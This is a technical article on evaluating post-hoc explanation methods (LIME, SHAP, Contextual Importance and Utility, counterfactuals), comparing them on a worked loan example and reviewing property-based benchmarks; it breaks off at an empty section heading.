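# Evaluating post-hoc explanation methods on property-based benchmarks

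## Post-hoc explanations and why they are scored on properties

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained machine-learning model's output, made after training and without changing the model. People want these explanations because many accurate models, including neural networks and large collections of decision trees, are black boxes, meaning that nobody can follow how they compute an output from an input. A short linear formula or a small decision tree doesn't need a post-hoc explanation, since a reader can trace its result by hand. The field that develops explanation methods is called explainable AI, or XAI. Canha (2022), in *Building a Benchmark Framework for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, found 131 post-hoc methods in the survey literature, nearly all published since 2010.

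Someone choosing among these methods usually has no way to check which one gives the right explanation. Researchers therefore name properties that a good explanation should have, such as accuracy about the model or stability under small changes, and score the methods on those.

Explanation methods differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for a single output, such as one refused loan, and a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour across all inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that local explanations suit people who need a justification for one decision, while global ones suit scientific work and the search for bias. Methods also differ in the access they need. A model-agnostic method uses only inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. A model-specific method uses the model's internals, such as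 the branches of a decision tree or the layers of a neural network, so it works only on models that have them.

### One loan decision in three forms

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay, and lends when the estimate is at least 0.50. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the model uses only two inputs, each with two categories, and that a quarter of applicants fall into each of the four combinations.

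| | Debt under £10,000 | Debt £10,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Income £35,000 or more | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Income under £35,000 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Ana earns £28,000 and owes £12,000. Her score is 0.20 and the bank turns her down.

A feature-score explanation gives each input a number, such as −0.225 for income and −0.175 for debt, measured from the average applicant's 0.60. A rule gives a condition that is enough for the outcome. For example, if income is under £35,000 and debt is £10,000 or more, the bank refuses. Anchors, a later method from the team that developed LIME, produces rules of this kind. A counterfactual example describes a nearby case with a different result, such as "If Ana had owed less than £10,000, she would have got the loan."

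All three explanations are true of the model, but they are useful for different things. Ana can't tell from the scores whether paying off some debt would be enough. She can tell from the counterfactual, but it doesn't show how much each input weighed. Only the rule states clearly which other applicants it applies to, here a quarter of them. These forms are awkward to compare because some questions that make sense for one form hardly make sense for another.

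### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME relies on the idea that a complicated function may look nearly straight close to one point, so a simple surrogate model can imitate it there.

1. Recode the case as a row of ones and zeros. A one means that a feature keeps its present value (for tabular data, usually its present range), and a zero means that it does not.
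2. Sample many altered cases by switching features at random, and run the model on each.
3. Weight each sample by its proximity to the original case, $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls off.
4. Fit a linear model with few features to the weighted outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for

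$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $g$ is a surrogate from a class $G$ of simple models, $z'$ is the recoded form of the sample $z$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complexity, such as a cap on the number of features.

Ana's case has only four possible samples. If the weight halves with each changed feature, their weights are 1, ½, ½ and ¼, and the weighted fit is 0.99, minus 0.43 for low income and minus 0.33 for high debt. For Ana, the fit gives 0.22, while the model gives 0.20. This small error is unavoidable because low income lowers the model's output more when debt is also high, and a sum of separate effects cannot express that.

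Ana's coefficients depend on the kernel width, moving towards −0.50 and −0.40 when the kernel is very narrow and towards −0.40 and −0.30 when it is very wide. For tabular data, the LIME software sets the width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and Canha found no stated reason for that choice. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves warn that a model may be so nonlinear, even near the case being explained, that no linear surrogate is faithful to it.

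### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payout fairly among players who earned it together. In explanations the features are the players, and the payout is the gap between the model's output for this case and its average output. Write $v(S)$ for the output to expect when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and $F$ for the set of all features. The share of feature $i$ is

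$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Suppose the features are revealed one at a time. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is the change in the expected output when feature $i$ is revealed, averaged over all these orders.

With two features there are two orders, each with weight ½. Knowing nothing about Ana, one expects 0.60, the average of the whole table. Knowing only her income, one expects 0.40, the average of 0.60 and 0.20. Knowing only her debt, one expects 0.45, and knowing both, 0.20. So

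$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac12(0.40-0.60)+\tfrac12(0.20-0.45)=-0.225$$

$$\phi_{\text{debt}}=\tfrac12(0.45-0.60)+\tfrac12(0.20-0.40)=-0.175$$

The two shares add up to −0.40, which is exactly the distance from 0.60 down to 0.20.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on this formula. They proved that, among explanations that are sums of feature effects, including LIME's, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The effects must add up to the model's output. A missing feature must have zero effect. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs, its effect must not fall. The proof applies only to sums and does not show that a sum is the right form for an explanation.

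Shapley values are hard to compute exactly because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature, exceeding a million at twenty features, and because most models cannot run with an input missing. SHAP fills in missing inputs from background data and averages the model's outputs. It usually assumes that features are independent, so when they are not, the filled-in inputs can form unrealistic combinations.

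To avoid going through every set, one can sample: pick a random order and a random background row, record how the output changes when the feature's real value goes in, and average over many draws. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's own estimator, needs fewer runs of the model for similar accuracy. It switches features on and off and fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does, but with the weights

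$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $M$ is the number of features and $|z'|$ is how many of them are switched on. The weight is infinite when all features are off or all are on, which forces the fit through 0.60 and 0.20 in Ana's case. Income alone moves the expected output by −0.20 and debt alone by −0.15. That leaves −0.05 of the required −0.40 unassigned, least squares splits it evenly, and the result is −0.225 and −0.175 again.

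The SHAP software also includes a model-specific explainer, TreeExplainer, which works only on models made of decision trees, whereas its KernelExplainer works on any model (Islam, Weber and colleagues, *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*).

### Shuffling, curves and counterfactual search

Permutation importance is a global score that measures how much a model's error grows when one feature's column is shuffled. Leo Breiman devised it for random forests in 2001, and *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) extended it to any prediction model under the name model reliance.

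A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output at each value of one feature, with the other features left as they are in the data. For the bank it rises from 0.40 at low income to 0.80 at high income. A single-instance input-output plot, or individual conditional expectation plot, draws the same curve for one case alone, and for Ana it rises from 0.20 to 0.70. (Contextual Importance and Utility, or CIU, takes its two numbers from the range of outputs along such a curve.)

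Averaging can hide effects that differ between cases. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, simulated 1,000 observations in which the outcome rose steeply with one feature for about half the cases and fell steeply with it for the rest. The partial dependence plot of the model they trained was nearly flat, as though the feature had no effect. The curves for individual cases showed both slopes.

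Counterfactual examples come from a search. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for an altered case $x'$ that brings the model's output to a wanted value $y'$ while staying close to the original $x$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x'),\qquad d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

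In practice, one raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to $y'$. Dividing by $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, makes features with different units comparable. Summing absolute differences tends to leave most features unchanged.

The explanation can depend on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades. For a student with a grade-point average of 3.7 and an entrance-exam score of 48, they searched for the change that would lower the prediction to the average. With plain squared distance, the search gave a grade-point average of −1.6, which is impossible. With the distance above, the grade-point average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

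Even a sensible distance leaves several possible answers. Ana would get the loan if she had less debt or if her income were £35,000. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several counterfactuals.

### Why the correct explanation is usually unknown

Ana's model fits in a table of four numbers, so all of it is visible. LIME still gives her income −0.43 while SHAP gives it −0.225, and neither number is a mistake. LIME's coefficient compares her with someone whose income is on the other side of the line. The Shapley value compares her with the average applicant, and half of all applicants also have low incomes. Deciding which number is correct requires a definition of "the effect of income", and the field has not agreed on one. Checking an explanation of a real model is harder still, because there is no table to check it against. Islam and colleagues call the absence of true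 feature scores a fundamental problem for evaluation. Known answers exist mainly for data or models that were built to have them.

A strange-looking explanation may mean that the method failed, or that the method worked and the model itself behaves strangely. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) collects this and other arguments against judging an explanation by whether it seems reasonable.

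Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that separated newsgroup posts on atheism from posts on Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's main reasons included words like "Posting" and "Host". These look absurd as reasons, but "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier could easily have relied on it. A reviewer who marked explanations down for looking absurd would have penalised LIME for what was probably its most useful output.

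Researchers therefore score explanations on properties, which are qualities an explanation should have whatever its content. Stability, for example, means that the explanation changes little when one recomputes it or alters the input slightly. A metric is a formula or procedure for scoring a property. To score stability, one could rerun the method twenty times and either take the average spread of the feature scores or count how often the same three features score highest. These two metrics may rank methods differently. A property-based benchmark evaluates every method with the same data, models, properties and metrics.

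A property's name doesn't reliably indicate what a metric measures. Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, describe two papers that both report "stability". One measures how similar the model's predictions are for the same adversarial sample, an input altered to fool the model. The other scores a rule by $(n+1)/(m+K)$, where $m$ is the number of cases the rule covers, $n$ the number of those it gets right, and $K$ the number of classes. With two classes, a rule that is right on the only case it covers scores 0.67, and a rule that is right on all 98 cases it covers scores 0.99. This score sensibly penalizes rules with little evidence behind them, but computing it doesn't involve changing an input or running the method again.

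### Tests with and without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part. In an application-grounded test, experts use the explanations in their real work. For example, loan officers might review actual refusals while researchers count how many wrong ones they catch. In a human-grounded test, lay people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation. A functionally-grounded test uses a computed proxy for explanation quality instead of human participants, and most property-based benchmarks are of this kind.

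Functionally-grounded tests take few resources to run and are repeatable, and they dominate the literature, according to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026). Their weakness is that the scores may not reflect what users need. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider these tests most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the kind of explanation being tested, though they also accept them for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical.

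Tests of what people prefer do not measure fidelity. Stefanowski reports a survey in which 148 respondents chose the best explanations of how networks recognised animals in photographs. ProtoPNet won with 1,045 points, against 763 and 643 for the two other methods, but respondents with no experience of explanation methods preferred the runner-up. The survey is good evidence of what people like, but it cannot show which highlighted regions the networks actually used, so a vote of this kind cannot replace a fidelity score.

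Many authors do neither kind of test. Mainali and Weber reviewed 187 papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied a model to a practical problem, called it explainable or interpretable, and referred to SHAP or LIME. They found no evaluation of the explanations in 152 of them (81%), even though they counted any qualitative or quantitative experiment, including a case study.

Papers that used existing explanation methods evaluated them less often than papers that proposed new ones. Of the 49 papers that proposed a new method, 16 evaluated it, compared with 19 of the 138 that used existing methods (about 14%). These figures are approximate because the sample included only open-access papers and a single reader examined the full texts, but only a very large error would change the overall result.

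Evaluation is better in papers that introduce explanation methods, at least at the main conferences. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 of these papers from 2014 to 2020 and found that one in three relied only on hand-picked examples, while one in five included a test with users.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, report a far lower figure for human testing, 128 of 18,254 papers (0.7%). This is probably too low, because they scored only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation", and counted a paper that mentioned its user study only in the main text as having none. They point out that even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be only 7%. Perhaps more telling, 109 of the 237 on-topic papers they read had not tested their explanations on anyone, although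 all 237 had wording about human testing or feedback in their titles or abstracts.

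## Feature importance, feature influence and contextual utility

LIME and SHAP define the effect of Ana's income differently, so evaluators have to write down what each method's numbers mean before comparing them. Otherwise, they may mark a method down for failing to measure something its designers never tried to measure.

Most of the difficulty comes from confusing importance with influence. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (Främling, 2023) defines importance, as decision theorists do, as how much changing a feature can change the outcome, compared with other features. Influence is how far the feature's current value pushes the outcome above or below a baseline. Främling, who invented Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU), argues that LIME and SHAP report influence and that people read it as importance. Many authors add to the confusion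 by using "effect", "influence" and "importance" interchangeably.

### Two numbers from utility theory

The distinction comes from multi-attribute utility theory, which models how people judge options that have several attributes, such as a car's price, size and performance. In its simplest form the value of an option is a weighted sum:

$$u(x)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(x_i)$$

The weight $w_i$ is the importance of attribute $i$, and the weights add up to 1. The utility function $u_i$ turns the attribute's raw value into a score between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). A buyer who cares a great deal about price but thinks this car's price is terrible would give price a large weight and this car's price a utility near 0.

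For a linear model with weights $w_i$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i-E[X_i])$, which does not by itself determine the weight. For example, a Shapley value of zero may mean that the model ignores the feature or that the feature's value equals its average.

Främling developed CIU to compute importance and utility separately for any model, including models without explicit weights. He first described it in 1992, but no papers on it appeared between 1996 and 2019. Much of the published case for CIU comes from Främling and his co-authors, so the arguments are worth checking on examples small enough to work by hand.

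### The formulas

Take the case to be explained, hold every other feature fixed, and vary feature $i$ over all its values. Call the lowest and highest outputs $y^{\min}_i$ and $y^{\max}_i$, and let $\mathrm{MIN}$ and $\mathrm{MAX}$ be the ends of the whole output range. Contextual importance (CI) and contextual utility (CU) are

$$CI_i=\frac{y^{\max}_i-y^{\min}_i}{\mathrm{MAX}-\mathrm{MIN}},\qquad CU_i=\frac{f(x)-y^{\min}_i}{y^{\max}_i-y^{\min}_i}$$

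The bank's model gives a probability, so its output can range from 0 to 1. With Ana's debt fixed, changing her income moves the output between 0.20 and 0.70, so income has a CI of 0.50. Her current output is at the bottom of that range, so income has a CU of 0. Changing her debt instead moves the output between 0.20 and 0.60, so debt has a CI of 0.40 and a CU of 0.

Any report of CI values needs to state the denominator, which is the output range. Främling uses a range of 0 to 1 for classifiers and suggests the lowest and highest outputs in the training data for regression. With the range in Ana's table, 0.20 to 0.90, her CIs would be 0.71 and 0.57. All features share the denominator, so changing it does not affect their order.

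The formula for CU also assumes that a higher output is better. For house prices between $5,000 and $50,000, a seller would give $50,000 a utility of 1, while a buyer might give it 0. Reversing the scale replaces CU with 1 − CU and does not change CI. If the bank had explained the probability of default, Ana's low income would have a CU of 1, because it is the income value that gives the highest probability of default.

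To allow comparison with LIME and SHAP, Främling also defines contextual influence:

$$\phi_i=CI_i\times(CU_i-CU_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $CU_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a neutral point, by default 0.5. Ana's income gets −0.25 and her debt −0.20. *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values* (Främling, Westberg and colleagues, 2021) doubles the result so that it runs from −1 to 1. Främling's 2023 paper omits the doubling from its formula. Its results for an artificial non-linear function follow that formula, but its results for the Titanic and Adult datasets are twice as large as the formula gives. The doubling can't change the order of features, but it would distort any metric that compares sizes.

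Ana's low income therefore has five possible numbers:

| Number | What it measures | Ana's income | What zero means |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME coefficient | Slope of a linear fit around the case | −0.43 | The fit found no effect nearby |
| Shapley value | Share of the gap between this output and the average | −0.225 | No effect, or effects that cancel out |
| CI | Part of the output scale that this feature can cover | 0.50 | Changing this feature alone does nothing |
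| CU | Place of the present output in the reachable range | 0 | The present value is the worst one |
| Contextual influence | CI times the distance of CU from neutral | −0.25 | No importance, or a neutral value |

### Estimating the range

CIU needs only the lowest and highest outputs for each feature. Främling (2024), in *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python*, describes how the py-ciu package looks for them:

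1. For a categorical feature, try every category.
2. For a numerical feature, try the lowest and highest allowed values.
3. Add random values from in between until there are enough samples (100 by default).
4. Add the case itself, run the model on everything, and keep the smallest and largest outputs.

The result is exact when the output only rises or only falls as the feature increases. Otherwise the true peak may lie between two samples, so the estimated range can be too narrow but never too wide.

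The allowed values come from the user or the training data, and CI does not depend on how common they are. If one applicant in the training data earned £5 million, CI is calculated by varying every applicant's income up to £5 million, which may raise the CI of income for all of them. A single unusual record affects Shapley values less because they average over the background data.

### The most important course with no influence

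Främling explains the distinction with a student's average grade. Each course's weight is its share of the credits, and its utility is the mark on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the student takes three courses and the neutral mark is 0.5.

| Course | Weight | Mark | Influence | Gain from a perfect mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

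The average is 0.52, and the influences add up to 0.02, its difference from 0.50. Course C carries half the credits but has no influence. The student also has the most to gain there, since a perfect mark would add 0.25. (Py-ciu can draw this possible gain, CI × (1 − CU), as the unfilled part of a bar.) A student who used the influences to decide where to study would work on course A and ignore course C.

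Främling argues that the calculation of an average grade involves no influence until someone introduces a reference group. If the student's classmates averaged 0.7 in course C, the course's influence relative to them would be −0.10, even though the student's marks and the weights had not changed. This is a real objection to calling influence "importance", but a weaker objection to influence itself, because students often want to know how they did compared with their class.

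### The sombrero

With a non-linear model, importance also depends on the case. Främling and colleagues use a function shaped like a Mexican hat, with a peak of 1 in the middle and ripples around it:

$$y=\frac{\sin r}{r},\qquad r=\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$$

Both inputs run from −10 to 10, and the output from −0.217 to 1. The case is $x_1=-7.5$, $x_2=-1.5$, where the output is 0.128. Varying $x_1$ takes the output from −0.217 to 0.664, since this path climbs most of the way up the hat. Varying $x_2$ crosses only the ripples, from −0.091 to 0.128. So

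$$CI_1=\frac{0.881}{1.217}=0.724,\quad CI_2=\frac{0.219}{1.217}=0.18,\quad CU_1=\frac{0.345}{0.881}=0.392,\quad CU_2=1$$

In this context $x_1$ is four times as important as $x_2$. The scaled influences are

$$2\times0.724\times(0.392-0.5)\approx-0.16,\qquad 2\times0.18\times(1-0.5)=0.18$$

The less important input has the larger influence because its value is the best possible, whereas $x_1$ is only slightly below neutral.

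This reversal depends on putting the neutral point at 0.5, so it isn't evidence against SHAP. *Contextual Importance and Utility* (Främling, 2022) gives Shapley values for the same point of 0.061 for $x_1$ and 0.032 for $x_2$, the same order as their importance. The function's average output is only about a fifth of the way up its range. Moving the neutral point to 0.2 flips the sign for $x_1$ and nearly ties the two inputs, with scaled influences of 0.28 and 0.29. Främling defends 0.5 as a constant that people can understand as "averagely good/bad", but it is far from the average on a lopsided function like this one.

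The sombrero function also shows why the random samples matter. With only the current value and the two ends of the range, the estimated CI of $x_1$ would be 0.16 instead of 0.72, because the function's highest and lowest points both lie between those ends.

### When neither feature matters alone

CIU also has a blind spot. Suppose a second bank lends only to people with high income and low debt. Let $x_1=1$ mean high income, $x_2=1$ mean low debt, and $f=x_1\ \mathrm{AND}\ x_2$, so that $f=1$ means a loan. An applicant at $(0,0)$ meets neither condition.

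This applicant would not get a loan by only raising their income or only lowering their debt. Both features therefore have a CI of 0, and their CU is undefined because it is 0 divided by 0. The zeros are accurate in the sense that neither change is enough alone, but "your income had no importance" is a poor explanation of a refusal by a bank that requires a high income.

Shapley values do better here. If the four combinations are equally common, one expects 0.25 knowing nothing. Once either feature is known to be 0, one expects 0. Each feature therefore gets

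$$\tfrac12(0-0.25)+\tfrac12(0-0)=-0.125$$

and the two shares add up to −0.25, the gap between the output and the average.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) made this argument before SHAP existed, in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, against methods that hide one feature at a time. In their example, (1 OR 1), the answer is still 1 if you hide either input, so such a method scores both inputs as irrelevant, at zero. Shapley values give each of them 1/8. Främling's own table for OR also has two zeros at (1,1), along with two undefined utilities.

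His reply is joint importance. The definition of CI works for any set of features $S$ varied together:

$$CI_S=\frac{y^{\max}_S-y^{\min}_S}{\mathrm{MAX}-\mathrm{MIN}}$$

For the refused applicant, varying income and debt together takes the output from 0 to 1. The pair has a CI of 1 because it can move the output across its full range, and a CU of 0 because the current values give the lowest possible output. A joint CI is at least as large as the CI of each feature alone, since varying more features can only widen the range, but it needn't equal their sum. In *Explainable AI Without Interpretable Model* (Främling, 2020), a neural network classifies iris flowers. For one flower's Versicolor score, petal length has a CI of 0.640, petal width has a CI of 0.388, and the two together have a CI of 0.895.

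The reply works if someone tries the right set, but twenty features make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If the bank had three conditions and the applicant failed all of them, each feature alone and each pair would have a CI of 0, and only the triple would have a CI of 1. The Shapley values would be about −0.04 each, and nobody would have to guess the set. Främling would group features by what the audience understands, such as "garage" and "basement" for a house, rather than search for dependencies. This makes explanations easier to read, but it can hide an interaction between two groups. Larger groups also need more computation, because py-ciu tries every combination of lowest and highest values, which takes 1,024 model runs for ten numerical features.

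A joint CI also does not divide the credit among the features. If a benchmark requires one score per feature, CIU gives two zeros in the AND case, and the benchmark's users must either accept the tie or fix the groups in advance. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, credits CIU with faithful explanations that account for interactions, in contrast to LIME and SHAP. That overstates what single-feature CI does, since it misses the only interaction in this bank's model.

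### Objections to Shapley values as importance scores

Like Främling, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object to Shapley values. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, they accept that the values make sense for additive models but show how they go wrong for others. If a model multiplies independent inputs that average zero, every input gets the same Shapley value, whatever its own value. With two inputs at 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each Shapley value is 0.5. If both inputs can run from −10 to 10, changing the 10 can only move the output between −1 and 1, while changing the 0.1 can move it between −100 and 100, so their CIs are 0.01 and 1.

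Kumar and colleagues also consider someone who wants a higher output. Let $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, so that the average output is 0. A person at $x=1$ gets an output of 2 and a Shapley value of +2. Because their $x$ is above average and helped them, they might try to raise it further. Their output would then fall, because $f$ peaks at $x=1$. CU is 1 here, which correctly indicates that changing $x$ cannot raise the output.

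*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of example into a theorem. The theorem covers methods, including SHAP, whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and which treat each feature separately when the model is a sum of single-feature functions. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, no rule for inferring from these scores alone whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases slightly is guaranteed to beat random guessing. This is because two models can be given the same scores, even though one rises near the case and the other falls, by adjusting how they behave far away from it.

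People draw such conclusions in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a clinical-trial study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival, but a value near zero doesn't imply this.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and a normally trained model may be less of a problem. But the researchers also found average-case failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. CI is a simple version of this approach, though it would not answer their question either, because it covers a feature's whole range. It can be high because of a jump in the output far from the current value, even when the output is flat nearby.

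More exact calculation doesn't solve the problem. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) proves that even with independent features and no estimation error, Shapley values can credit a feature that the model doesn't use at the point in question, and shows that LIME has the same weakness. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a model returns $a$ when a switch is off and $b$ when it is on. Both $a$ and $b$ are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the switch is on half the time. When the switch is off and $b=1$, changing $b$ does nothing, so its CI is 0, but its Shapley value is 0.125. This is because in half of the orders in which the features can be revealed, $b$ comes before the switch, and learning that $b=1$ then raises the expected output by 0.25.

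Whether that is an error depends on the question. The 0.125 correctly describes what someone learns from $b$ before seeing the switch, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know what the model used.

Another criticism of Shapley values uses a logical definition of relevance. A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one irreducible rule, meaning a rule that guarantees the output but would no longer do so if any of its conditions were dropped. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives functions for which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of 0 while an irrelevant one does not. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in boolean functions with any number of variables.

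This argument can also count against CIU. At (0,0), "income is low" and "debt is high" each guarantee a refusal by the second bank. Both features are relevant by the logical definition, but single-feature CI gives both of them 0, so it fails the test that Shapley values pass here.

### What influence is good for

The usual criticism of influence is that it is uninformative when a case is close to the baseline. If every feature has an average value, every SHAP value may be zero, even for features that could change the outcome completely. Främling calls this a "null explanation". Sampling Shapley values makes the problem worse, because the estimates scatter around zero and their signs can change from run to run. Främling acknowledges that LIME and his own contextual influence have the same problem.

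The complaint, though, is about average feature values, which are different from an average output. Suppose Ben earns £28,000 like Ana but owes only £4,000. The first bank's model gives him 0.60, exactly the average. His Shapley values are −0.175 for income and +0.175 for debt, which add up to zero but show that his low income lowered his score as much as his low debt raised it. Even when all the values are zero, they are still an answer to the question "what sets this person apart from the average applicant?"

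Influence values are also additive, unlike CI and CU. Ana's Shapley values add up to −0.40, the gap between her score and the average, so a reader can say that income accounts for a bit more than half of that gap. Štrumbelj and Kononenko value additivity because it makes contributions easier to compare across cases and models. CIU is deliberately not additive. For example, an exclusive OR returns 1 when one input is 1 and the other is 0. Each input then has a CI and a CU of 1, so the products of CI and CU add up to 2, twice the output.

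Shapley values can also use a baseline other than the overall average. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that the person asking for an explanation should choose the reference population deliberately, because that choice determines which question the explanation answers. The applicants whom the bank accepts make up three of the four cells in the table, and their average score is 0.73. When Ana is compared with them, her Shapley values become −0.30 for income and −0.23 for debt, which add up to the new gap of −0.53. This comparison is probably closer to what a refused applicant wants to know than a comparison with everybody. It also answers part of Kumar and colleagues' criticism that nobody may ever have an output equal to the average, as at the second bank, where the average is 0.25 but no applicant receives that score.

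CIU can also make comparisons, but they are harder to interpret. Främling uses one house's CU as the neutral point for another and finds that the basement of a $740,222 house is about 14% better than that of a $568,000 house, though he wonders what 14% means for a basement.

The baselines of the two methods are also hard to match, because $CU_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a position within each feature's own reachable range. In his Titanic example, Främling sets $CU_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to the average survival probability to give contextual influence and SHAP the same reference value. If one sets it to 0.60 for Ana, the neutral output for income is 60% of the way from 0.20 to 0.70, which is 0.50. Her contextual influences are then −0.30 and −0.24, which sum to −0.54, compared with −0.40 for SHAP. A benchmark that treats the two as estimates of the same quantity would record a disagreement caused only by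 their definitions.

On balance, the critics are right that Shapley values are not importance scores, and a benchmark shouldn't score them as if they were. CI and CU suit users who want to know what could change the result, while Shapley values suit those who want to know why it differs from the results of a chosen comparison group. Shapley values also detect interactions such as AND without requiring features to be grouped.

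### Impossible inputs

LIME and CIU share SHAP's problem with correlated features, which can lead them to create unrealistic inputs. If the bank's data also contained age and years in work, varying age alone would produce a 20-year-old with thirty years' experience. The training data would contain no one like that, so the model's output there would be unreliable. Kumar and colleagues describe a model whose third feature is always the product of the other two, which makes nearly every altered input impossible. They also cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real applicants' data but behave differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP uses, so that the explanations look fair.

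Främling responds that many models never produce outputs beyond the proper range, even on strange inputs, and he regards the problem as harmless for the ones he names, random forests and other tree-based models. But staying within the range doesn't make the problem harmless. If outputs range from 0 to 1, an output of 0.95 for an impossible applicant still raises the CI of age when no real applicant could reach 0.95. For outputs that do leave the proper range, he suggests keeping only samples close to the training data, or treating a CI above 1 as a sign that the model is unstable, but he leaves both for later research.

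A single bad sample distorts CIU more than it distorts an average, because CI depends on the highest and lowest outputs. Suppose 99 of 100 altered inputs give outputs between 0.40 and 0.60, and one impossible input gives 0.95. That input raises the CI from 0.20 to 0.55, but it changes the average output by less than 0.01.

SHAP can instead fill in missing features only with values consistent with the known ones, but this creates other difficulties. The exact calculation requires a separate distribution for every set of features. A feature the model never uses can also receive influence because it is correlated with one the model does use. Kumar and colleagues show that if the data contain two copies of the same column, the Shapley values of all the features depend on whether the copies are counted as one feature or two.

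In CIU, only two altered inputs determine a feature's CI and CU, the one with the lowest output and the one with the highest. Whoever runs the comparison can at least print these two and easily check whether each describes a person who could exist.

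## Choosing the properties and weighting them before the test

CIU, LIME and SHAP measure different things, so which one does best in a comparison depends partly on what the tester scores. The tester should choose what to score based on how people will use the explanations.

### From a purpose to a short list

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to evaluate explanations without human participants, suggests three steps. The tester first notes what form the explanations take, because a metric for rules may not work on feature scores. The tester then chooses the properties that matter most for the goal, and finally chooses the metrics. One way to find the properties is to consider what would go wrong if an explanation were bad.

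For an engineer debugging a model, the worst explanation would leave out the feature that causes the fault, so fidelity matters most and a long list is acceptable. Plausibility shouldn't count at all, because a feature that looks absurd can be a valuable finding, as "Posting" was in the newsgroup classifier.

A bank that must give a regulator its reasons for refusing loans would test explanation methods for fidelity, stability and coverage. An explanation with low fidelity could give a false reason, which would mislead the applicant. If two runs of a method gave the same applicant different reasons, the bank would struggle to defend either. If the method failed on some cases, those applicants would get no reason.

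A patient who wants to lower a predicted risk of heart disease needs a short explanation that names something they can change. Age may be the most important feature, but nobody can change it. The explanation also needs a minimum level of fidelity, since short, practical advice can still be wrong. Even a perfectly faithful explanation only describes what would lower the model's prediction. The same change may not lower the patient's actual risk, and none of these properties measures whether it would.

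Practical limits shorten the list of metrics further. Some metrics require retraining the model or building data with known answers. Dembinsky and colleagues think these are better suited to researchers judging a method in general than to someone with a fixed application. They also warn about circular tests. For example, a counterfactual search already optimizes for closeness to the original case, so scoring its results on closeness rewards the method for meeting its own objective.

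### How the main lists differ

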